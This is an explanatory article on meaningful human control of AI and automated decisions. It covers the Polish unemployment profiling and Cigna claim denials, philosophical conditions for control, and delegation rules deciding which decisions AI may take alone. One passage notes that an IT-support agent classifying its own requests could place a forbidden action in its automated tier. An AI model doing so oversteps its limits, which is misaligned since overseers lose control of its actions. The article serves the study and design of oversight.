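# Meaningful human control of AI: deciding in advance what a system may do alone and explaining its decisions afterwards

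## What is meaningful human control, and why is a human in the loop not enough?

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should be able to influence what an automated system does, understand enough to do so, and answer for the result. Campaigners first applied the phrase to weapons that choose their own targets. It now also applies to software that makes or shapes decisions with serious consequences in other fields, including driving, medicine, insurance and public administration. Organisations commonly try to achieve this control by having a person check the software's output. Polish job centres did this from 2014, and their experience shows that a person can be involved in every decision but control few of them.

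The Polish employment service sorted unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to *Poland*, an account published by the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, a computer calculated each profile from 24 data points. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk matched the person's answers to fixed lists. About two thirds of people were assigned to the second profile, which qualified them for the most help. Around 30% were assigned to the third, for people facing serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. The clerk then accepted or refused the computer's result.

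The scheme's designers intended the profile as advice, with staff keeping the final say. Early statistics put the override rate (the share of a system's outputs that staff change or reject) at just under 1 in 100. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the scheme, notes that the software also recorded every change to the automatic classification and required the clerk to type in a justification. Disagreeing with the computer therefore took more effort than agreeing with it and left the clerk more exposed to blame.

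A low override rate doesn't by itself show that staff are deferring to a system, because they would also rarely override a very accurate one. But Poland's state audit office found the country's profiling system ineffective. It also found it potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff who thought poorly of the tool still went on confirming its results. Practice also varied, even though clerks had the same software and the same formal powers. In many areas the computer in effect decided, while in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment.

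The American health insurer Cigna used a list that matched diagnoses to the tests and treatments it would pay for, and company doctors signed the resulting refusals. Internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum show that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The list was a simple matching rule that a doctor could have understood, so the weakness was in how the company had arranged the review.

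Organisations still offer a reviewer's presence as a safeguard. In an opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) writes that the US Department of Homeland Security avoids classifying AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a human reviews their output, and calls this defence a fallacy. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term, modelled on "greenwashing", for the wider habit of mentioning a human in the loop to reassure people, without evidence that the human has any effect. They add that a law covering only fully automated decisions gives a company a reason to mention the human and say no more.

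### Where the term came from

Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The British government had told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note accepted that an unmanned aircraft could, in principle, legally fire based on its own sensors, without a human authorising the shot. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and argued that "human control" needed a definition. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so "human control" alone could describe almost any weapon.

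Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and listed what that would take. The operator and the planners need to know what is in the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. In a second paper that November, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the group wrote that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop guarantees nothing if that person simply presses a fire button every time a light comes on.

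Diplomats took up the phrase in UN talks on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credited Article 36 with coining the phrase. The institute liked its stress on the quality of control and its implication that people are responsible for each attack. But it warned that "meaningful" is subjective, and that speakers were already dropping "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what people were supposed to control. It also cited the defence analyst Paul Scharre's objection that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards.

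Supporters answered that the vagueness was deliberate. In their 2016 briefing for the talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes derived the requirement from two premises. The first was that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and the second was that a human pressing "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding, does not amount to control. They left states to negotiate everything between those two points, and used the word "meaningful" to mark what was still undecided. That is a fair defence of a diplomatic slogan, but it is less help to a hospital or a job centre that has to decide what its staff will do.

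In 2018, five years after the phrase appeared, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a philosophical theory of meaningful human control based on two conditions, tracking and tracing. By then the problem clearly extended beyond weapons. The philosopher Linda Eggert raised three difficulties with controlling lethal systems, concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility, and Wilson and colleagues find all three in healthcare, finance, vehicles and aviation. Article 36 (2024) has since argued that rules should start from people's understanding and control of a process rather than from the technical object, which makes the idea easier to apply outside weapons. The Polish case fits that view well, since the same software left clerks in control in some offices and not in others.

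### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The term "human in the loop" is older than "meaningful human control" and much less precise. Researchers use it for a worker who labels training examples for a learning system, and also for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting such cases by cause and effect, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing.

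A person is in the loop if no decision takes effect until they have acted on it. Their contribution is constitutive, and Baum and Laux compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the decision goes ahead without them but they could have stopped or changed it. Their role is then corrective, which Baum and Laux compare to a switch. The difference can be small in practice. On a well-known scale of automation levels from 2000, one level has the computer carry out a suggestion if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer acts. This is only one step on the scale, but for Baum and Laux it changes the kind of role the person has, because the computer now acts if the person does nothing.

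Baum and Laux define only "in the loop" and "on the loop". By the same test, a person is out of the loop when the process neither waits for them nor leaves them any way to change the output in time. A person's position depends on which decision is being made, so one car can involve all three. It may ask the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), choose a new route around traffic unless the driver objects (on the loop), and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react (out of the loop). Someone may still have set the brake's sensitivity beforehand, though, which Baum and Laux count as an advance form of being on the loop.

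"Out of the loop" has another meaning among engineers, who use it for an operator who has lost track of what the system is doing. A Cigna doctor whose signature released a batch of refusals had a causal role in the decisions but, if the former employees are right, was out of the loop in this sense. Baum and Laux hold that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine it is, but that clicking "approve" without judgment is not oversight. An overseer is ordinarily anyone assigned to watch, review, correct or stop an AI system in use, but Baum and Laux reserve the term for someone who has been prepared for the task and can intervene to reduce risk substantially. On their account, a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who approves decisions perfunctorily.

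A person who monitors a system and can intervene, instead of approving each decision, must stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part. They may also lose the independence that makes their oversight useful. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a risk score against their own reading of a case with an intensive-care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that their sense of danger closely resembles the system's model. The doctor can still override an alert, but the system has partly shaped the judgment they use to do so.

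Wilson and colleagues would drop the phrase "in the loop" altogether. It comes from robotics, where signals run from sensors to a controller and back out to motors, and a human supervisor can join an actual circuit. A decision about a benefit claim has no such loop. The everyday sense is misleading too, because a colleague who is kept "in the loop" receives information but usually has nothing to do. The causal test resolves much of this objection, because anyone can check whether a process halts without a person. But it doesn't show whether that person ever changes anything for the better, which is harder to establish.

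### Automation bias and the responsibility gap

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer may approve a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because no alert appeared. Experiments have measured this bias in many settings, but it doesn't explain every low override rate. The Polish clerks deferred to the system because they lacked time and feared their supervisors, and training on the dangers of trusting computers would not have given them more time or made them less afraid.

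A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias, who named the problem in 2004, argued that the makers and operators of machines that keep learning while in use cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do, and that it is unjust to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. He concluded that neither the programmer, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine itself could justly be blamed for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon, and took this as a reason not to use such weapons.

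Roff and Moyes dispute this conclusion, arguing that much of the puzzle arises from treating weapons as agents when they are tools. If the rules require a person to control each attack, that person is responsible for it, and existing military law can settle most of the remaining questions. But their argument depends on the person having real control. In their own example, a commander is responsible for negligence in overseeing subordinates only if the commander had effective control of them. By that standard, adding a person who approves attacks without controlling them does not close a responsibility gap. It puts a name on record, and perhaps provides someone to blame, while the people who chose the system and set the workload are overlooked.

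### Control before, during and after use

Having a person at a screen is only one form of human control. Roff and Moyes divide control into three layers. Before use, people design, test and buy the system, train its users and limit where it may operate. During use, they judge whether it suits the situation and intervene when needed. Afterwards, they establish who was responsible, correct errors and impose consequences. Each layer affects the others. For example, a commander cannot predict what a weapon will do if its designers made it unpredictable, and people who expect to be held responsible for an outcome tend to take more care beforehand.

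Sensor-fused weapons show how much control can depend on the first layer. Shortly before launch, a commander chooses where the weapon will search. The weapon then strikes the first object that matches its target settings, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine, without further input from the commander. As Article 36 observed, a tractor or a school bus might match. Any control comes from the target settings, the size of the area and the length of time. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can know what else is inside it. The larger the area or the longer the time, the more the commander has to guess.

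Human limits make it hard to control a system while it is in use. A 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross accepted the usual requirements (predictable technology, accurate information, time to intervene, and accountability) but doubted that anyone could meet them in a meaningful way, partly because of the limits of human cognition. This doubt is strongest where machines act faster than people can follow. Baum and Laux suggest that for AI agents, which act quickly and at scale, limits set in advance may remain workable when live monitoring no longer is.

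Later review has a different weakness, which is that it comes too late for the decision under review. An auditor who finds a fault can change how the system treats future applicants, but people already affected have to appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a refusal based on its list. One who did was a doctor named Nick van Terheyden. An outside reviewer found that his $350 blood test had been justified, but not until seven months after the test.

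Designing for meaningful human control largely means fitting the three layers together. The limits set in advance should leave the overseer a task a person can do, and the records of what happened should let others check both the overseer and the limits. The layers did not fit together in Poland, where the rules were set centrally and the labour ministry resisted disclosing them, clerks had little time to question the results, and unemployed people had no right to learn the system's logic or demand that a person intervene. Effective correction came from outside the job centres. Campaigners went to court to obtain the scoring rules, the auditors issued their report, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

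## What conditions make human control meaningful?

Designers need a way to check whether the layers of control fit together. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an influential test based on the philosophy of free will. It has two necessary conditions, neither of which specifies direct control by an operator. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. It meets the tracing condition if others can trace an outcome to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

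### From free will to machines

Philosophers have long disagreed about how people can be responsible for actions that have causes, such as genes and upbringing. Some hold that responsibility requires a special human power to escape those causes. If they are right, no one would seem to be responsible for a decision handed to a machine. Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for a caused action, provided the right kind of process produced it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this view because such a process might include a machine.

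One account of meaningful human control adapts the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see strong reasons to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so the process does not respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen that method and is responsible for the result.

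Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership of the process into one they call tracing.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also base their tracking condition on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. A weapon's sensors pass this test for children near a target if they would report children whenever, and only when, children were there. A system with a good record can still fail the test. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Probabilistic software can pass,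 but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

Tracking covers reasons as well as facts, so the system should act differently if the people in charge had different reasons for acting. The theory leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. A car that will not exceed the speed limit may frustrate its driver, but it responds to the reasons of the legislators. The reasons also need not be good. If a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, the attack is under meaningful human control on this theory, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly guilty.

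### Tracing

Tracing starts from the case of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning from one person to the chain of people who design, program, operate or deploy a system. At least one of these people must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

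The same person must understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use, so a common division of labour does not meet the condition. Programmers may know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. Commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. This leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone has acted in good faith.

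*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that shows how both conditions work. The car keeps its lane, responds to pedestrians and other vehicles, and can normally finish a trip unaided, as its maker's advertising stresses. The driver must still stay alert throughout and take over when the car gives a visual warning and a loud noise, but the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

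To test tracking, a designer would ask what the car would do if the circumstances changed. If it recognised pedestrians mainly because they were on a crossing, it would fail in the same way as the wolf classifier, however good its record. It should also respond to traffic law and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, though not to one driver's own interpretation of them. Tracing looks doubtful too. The engineers know where the software is weak but rely on the driver to catch its mistakes. The driver has accepted that duty, but may have got the impression from the advertising that the car hardly needs a driver.

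Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest remedies that do not change the software. Separate lanes would keep automated cars away from pedestrians and cyclists whom they cannot handle safely. New training and licences could give drivers a more accurate idea of what the car can do. They also want research into whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to take over, because a duty that people cannot perform does not satisfy the tracing condition.

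### Why nobody has to press a button

Some opponents of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that people can control an outcome distant in time and space as long as the system between them and the outcome meets the two conditions. They partly accept the argument that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself.

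But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before using such a weapon, a general would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how secure it is against tampering, and whether staff could switch it off in time. A procedure can require these judgements even if the general is unable to make them. In 2018 they also thought that existing robots could not meet the tracking condition if left to start attacks unsupervised on an open battlefield.

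Papers from 2025 still disagree about weapons that operate with no human on the loop. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it, and argues that a weapon can extend its user's will with no human on the loop. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues for prohibiting out-of-the-loop weapons while allowing some on-the-loop weapons under restrictive conditions. A future weapon might meet both the tracking and tracing conditions, so the case for a permanent ban needs a further premise, such as that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill however well people control it.

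### Four properties to design for

An engineer cannot write "respond to moral reasons" into a specification, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four more concrete properties. They illustrate these with the car and with a hiring tool that scores recorded video interviews on candidates' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores.

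**A moral operational design domain.** Car engineers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a system was designed and tested and outside which it must not act alone. The moral version covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but using it that way is unacceptable. In hiring, the employer may want to process more applicants, while the applicants care about how they present themselves, and the designers have to address that conflict openly. Software can enforce a physical boundary, such as a permitted area on a map, but moral boundaries are likely to stay blurred, so people must also be free to decide that the tool should not be used in a given setting.

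People and the system need **compatible representations** of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the software is steering while the software is set to leave the steering to the driver. In hiring, an employer and a candidate may mean different things by "creativity", and the tool may measure something different from both.

**Responsibility matched by ability and authority.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

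ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A manager who may reject any of the tool's recommendations has authority, but lacks the ability to use it if they sign the list without assessing anyone on it. When a car warns its driver only at the last second, the driver still has authority and responsibility but lacks the ability to respond in time.

Meaningful human control requires explicit links between a system's actions and the people responsible for them. Anyone making a decision that shapes the system's behaviour should know at the time what they are responsible for. Afterwards, others should be able to trace an outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did, because others must be able to inspect the links. Such links are difficult to maintain when many people and several interacting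 technologies contribute to one result.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard each of the four properties as necessary but do not claim that together they are sufficient. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, and they do not say how much is enough. They developed the properties through discussion across several disciplines and illustrated them with scenarios, so showing whether systems built this way do better requires other evidence.

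### Four conditions for an overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a particular person oversees a system effectively. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and set four conditions for effectiveness.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a university admissions tool it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. A broken button does not count, and neither does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections.
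- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. They do not need complete knowledge.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. An exhausted person may lack self-control in this sense, as may someone whose watch is so uneventful that no normal person could stay attentive. A worker who slams the stop button by reflex still has it.
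- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist overseer of the admissions tool could use the power to override it to push down applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The racist overseer is fully responsible but ineffective, because their intentions are not fitting. A well-meaning person with no real power lacks causal power, and so is neither responsible nor effective.

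Strictly applied, the definition can be too lenient. A Cigna doctor who signed refusals in batches could have stopped them, but would not count as responsible because the doctor did not know enough about the patients. The drunk-driver reasoning behind tracing corrects this. Under it, the doctor can be responsible for having decided to work that way, and the managers for having designed the routine.

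An experiment gives some support for linking responsibility to power and knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. People can feel blameless when they are not, but tracing depends on somebody appreciating their own responsibility, and a job without real choices seems likely to weaken that appreciation.

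Tracking, the moral design domain and compatible representations are conditions on the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. The conditions set by Sterz and colleagues apply to an individual overseer. Tracing, the rule on ability and authority, and the explicit links connect the two levels, because they require the arrangement to put a suitable person in the right place. A design can meet the conditions at one level but not the other. For example, an automatic emergency brake can satisfy tracking and tracing without an overseer, while a capable and well-meaning overseer may be watching a system that responds to the wrong facts.

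Even the individual conditions depend heavily on the employer. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, which resembles what happened in Polish job centres. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to features of the work, such as whether it is stimulating and whether overseers have the chance to master it.

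### Whose reasons should the system follow?

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds that "reasons" in the tracking condition could mean either motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is the mental state that leads someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several researchers who developed the theory speak of systems following people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues this is a mistake, because the underlying theory of responsibility concerns normative reasons. An addict acts on a powerful motive but lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons to stop.

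In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) objects that a system should sometimes follow a bad motive. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where they will gamble away their child's college fund. A car that followed only good reasons would refuse, but that decision doesn't seem to be the car's to make. The moral design domain can address this problem by specifying that the passenger chooses the destination while traffic law governs the driving.

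Veluwenkamp raises a harder problem, which is how to tell who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone else. The driver and the engineer then share the same reason to avoid a crash, so the car's response to that reason does not show which of them was in control. Supporters of this account of control could reject such moral theories, go back to motives, or use tracing alone to assign responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, and the account loses little by it, since tracing already requires an identifiable person.

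### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection is that a system may identify every relevant reason and still have no best option. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. The same can happen when doctors must decide which of two patients receives the only available organ.

One proposed rule for cars ranks reasons by how closely they bear on the immediate action. When a driver wants to drive manually, her car hands over the controls. If she then fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes them back, because her immediate wish now conflicts with a broader reason, safety. The rule works well in this case, but Kozlovski argues that such a ranking needs a common scale, and there may be none. An officer responding to a mutiny has to weigh justice against expedience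 and deterrence against reconciliation, and inventing a score for each would not reveal a correct answer.

This also affects tracing. A doctor who follows a recommendation to give the organ to patient A must be able to explain why A came before B. "A is younger" is a reason to choose A, but it does not show that the reasons for choosing B were weaker.

Kozlovski discusses three responses without settling on one. Designers could adopt a more precise standard, a person could commit to one option and take ownership of it, or the system could decline to make a recommendation. A system that often declined would be much less useful. Doctors also face these choices without software, but software adds the danger that people will mistake a programmer's arbitrary tie-break for a finding. A tie-break that a named person chooses openly and in advance is still arbitrary, but that person can answer for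 it.

### What is the control for?

The phrase "meaningful human control" remains ambiguous even with these refinements. "Meaningful" may describe the control, the person or the decision. The person might need to be a qualified radiologist, for example, or some decisions may matter too much to hand over. The human may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person the system makes decisions about. Each may control something different, such as the training data, a single output or whether anyone may use the system at all. Giving a car's passenger more control does not help the cyclist who used to make eye contact with the driver before crossing. Tracking could also seem to require a machine that makes human-like decisions with nobody involved, so the theory needs tracing as well.

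Much of the ambiguity disappears once designers say what the control is for. Five common purposes call for different designs:

| Purpose | What the design needs |
|---|---|
| Safety and accuracy | People wherever tests show that they reduce errors |
| Responsibility and accountability | A clearly assigned person who knows enough to answer for the decision, and reasons that others can examine |
| Dignity | A person who makes the final decision to impose a grave harm |
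| Consent and democratic say | Enough information and power for the people affected to challenge or refuse the decision |
| Trust in an institution | A visible human role, whether or not it changes any decisions |

These purposes can conflict. If tests showed that a machine made fewer errors without a reviewer, a designer concerned only with safety would remove the reviewer, while one concerned with dignity might not. Designing for trust alone comes close to humanwashing. The purposes also call for different explanations. A user concerned with safety may only need to know when the system tends to fail, but someone refused parole needs the reasons in their own case.

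Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are chiefly concerned with responsibility, and Sterz and colleagues with risk. A benefits system could satisfy both accounts and still give claimants no say, so a designer who cares about consent has to provide for it separately. Before anyone uses a system, its design should answer these questions:

- What is the control for, and which purpose comes first if two conflict?
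- Whose reasons should the system follow for each kind of decision, and who chooses when the reasons do not settle it?
- What evidence shows that the system would respond correctly if the facts were different, and what stops it acting where that evidence runs out?
- Who understands the system's limits and also knows that they will answer for what it does?
- Can each overseer change the outcome, with enough knowledge and attention to do it well and no incentive to let errors pass?
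- Does anyone carry responsibility without the authority and ability to match?
- Can an outsider start from a harmful outcome and find the human decisions behind it?
- What can the people affected do if they disagree?

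## How can an organisation decide in advance which decisions AI may make alone?

A delegation rule is a written statement of which decisions a system may take alone, under what conditions and on whose authority, and it is made before the system is used. To write one, an organisation splits a process into functions, rates each decision for risk and chooses how much the system may do without a person. The rule also determines how much work is left for overseers, so a careless rule can leave them with an impossible task.

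Utah has defined in advance which prescriptions AI software may renew without a doctor's signature. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the state had begun a year-long trial of the software, made by a company called Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the software to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs the patient is already prescribed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

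### Splitting the process into functions

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. They paired these with a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. At one level the computer acts only if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless a person vetoes. A designer can choose a different level for each function.

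Engineers often placed a whole system at one point on a scale of automation levels, which suggests that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. The four functions have lasted better because they show where a person could usefully be involved.

Software that renews prescriptions gathers information by confirming the patient's identity, and analyses it by checking for reasons the drug might now be unsafe. It then decides whether to renew the prescription or refer the patient to a doctor, and acts by sending the renewal to a pharmacy. Utah began by automating every step except the last. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) assured the state's medical board that a licensed physician still approved every renewal before it went out.

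One private bank sets the limit at an earlier stage of the process. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Bank of Singapore uses AI agents to write memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax filings and company reports, draft the memo and check it. They cannot start work by themselves or decide anything about the client.

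Automating the steps before a decision can cause harm even when a person makes the decision itself. Polish job-centre clerks had the final say over each profile, but they nearly always followed the computer's analysis. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the federal rules to any system that makes or supports a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision.

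An organisation should rate each kind of decision separately, since one product may make several kinds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, gives the example of a system that looks for weaknesses by attacking software. The system may attack an isolated copy without approval, within set limits, but it needs a person's approval for each live target.

### Rating each decision

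Severity is the harm a wrong decision would do, and reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone could undo it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important factor, because an error that people can undo is only a setback. But undoing it has to work in practice. IMDA contrasts an agent that books meetings, which are easy to rebook, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also warns that changing a record may trigger a contract or a sale. A benefits office can reverse a wrong refusal, but the claimant may have lost their home months earlier.

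A person can approve a decision before it takes effect only if there is enough time for a competent reviewer to assess it. If the decision must take effect in two seconds and a proper review takes five minutes, prior approval is impossible, however high the stakes.

A system becomes less predictable as its task gets longer, as it gets more freedom to choose its own steps, and as it takes in more outside material that someone could have tampered with. It helps if the output can be checked independently. A conventional software test can check some properties, but a second AI model built from similar data may share the first one's mistakes. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, also rates what the system has shown it can do on the specific kind of task. Every system starts as "unproven", whatever its general abilities, and its rating rises only on evidence from work at lower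 levels of autonomy.

The last factor is the effect on people's rights. Canadian departments combine it with the others using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 risk questions. The total score, as a percentage of the 169 points available, puts the system in one of four levels. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, allowed decisions at the two lower levels without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, it required people to intervene at specific points and make the final decision.

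When points are added up, good marks in one area can offset terrible marks in another. The Canadian questions about a system's impact and the type of decision together carry 60 points, or about 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no points elsewhere would land in the second level, where no person has to take part, though real systems will usually score some points elsewhere. The instructions also tell departments that don't know an answer to pick the lowest-scoring option, which makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

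An organisation can avoid this by letting the worst factor cap the system's autonomy. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a system may act with full autonomy only if people can undo the action quickly, the possible harm is low, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence over the inputs. *HAIF* likewise limits high-consequence tasks to the lower two of its four tiers of autonomy, even if the system has a mature record and anyone can check the result.

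### Choosing how far the system may go

The ratings lead to one of four arrangements, which differ in what happens if no person does anything.

| Arrangement | If no person acts | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Solo action | The decision stands | Low harm, quick reversal and an independent check |
| Action with veto | The decision goes ahead | Limited, reversible harm and too little time for approval |
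| Prior approval | Nothing happens | Serious or lasting harm and enough time for a real review |
| No automation | Nothing happens until a person decides, perhaps with the system's information | High stakes and output that is hard to check, or a decision that belongs to a person |

For decisions that must be made faster than a person can review them, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person defines beforehand what the machine may do and within what bounds. A security system might block a suspicious internet address immediately, provided that the block expires automatically. Anything outside the envelope needs approval first, and the machine may not skip approval because an action is urgent.

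Dayos, a software company in Singapore, sorted its own IT support requests this way before letting an agent handle them. Staff scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It may not act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of the requests that the agent handled alone.

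This is one of the clearest published schemes, though the case study in IMDA's framework reports the money saved but not the errors made. The tiers also need careful boundaries, because an employee asking for access to a folder might be making both an "access request", which is in the automated tier, and a "permission modification", which is in the forbidden one. The agent itself reads and classifies each request, so it could mistakenly place a forbidden action in the automated tier.

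Other schemes define levels of oversight but do not yet set the thresholds between them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that banks let AI carry out small, reversible transactions alone. The bank would check intermediate transactions afterwards, approve larger ones beforehand and exclude AI from some altogether. The paper leaves the thresholds to future work.

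### When does a review pay for itself?

Where both solo action and prior approval seem acceptable, an organisation can compare their costs. Let *p* be the chance that the system errs, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches an error, *f* the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Review pays when:

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c

The first term is the saving from errors the reviewer catches. The second is the loss from correct outputs the reviewer makes worse. People planning a review easily forget this loss.

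Suppose a company uses AI to approve suppliers' invoices. The AI gets 2% wrong, an error costs 5,000 euros on average, and a review costs 15 euros. A hurried reviewer who catches 60% of the errors saves 60 euros per invoice (0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000). But if the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions, that costs 49 euros per invoice (0.98 × 0.01 × 5,000). The gain is then 11 euros, less than the cost of the review. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and wrongly changes only 0.2% of the correct decisions gains about 80 euros per invoice, well above the cost of the review.

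Spoiling matters so much because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. Rearranging the formula gives the error rate above which review pays:

p > (c/L + f) / (d + f)

The error rate above which review does more good than harm is about 2.1% for the hurried reviewer and about 0.55% for the careful one. Higher stakes lower the hurried reviewer's threshold only slightly, to 1.6% even if *L* ran to millions, because each output that reviewer spoiled would cost millions too.

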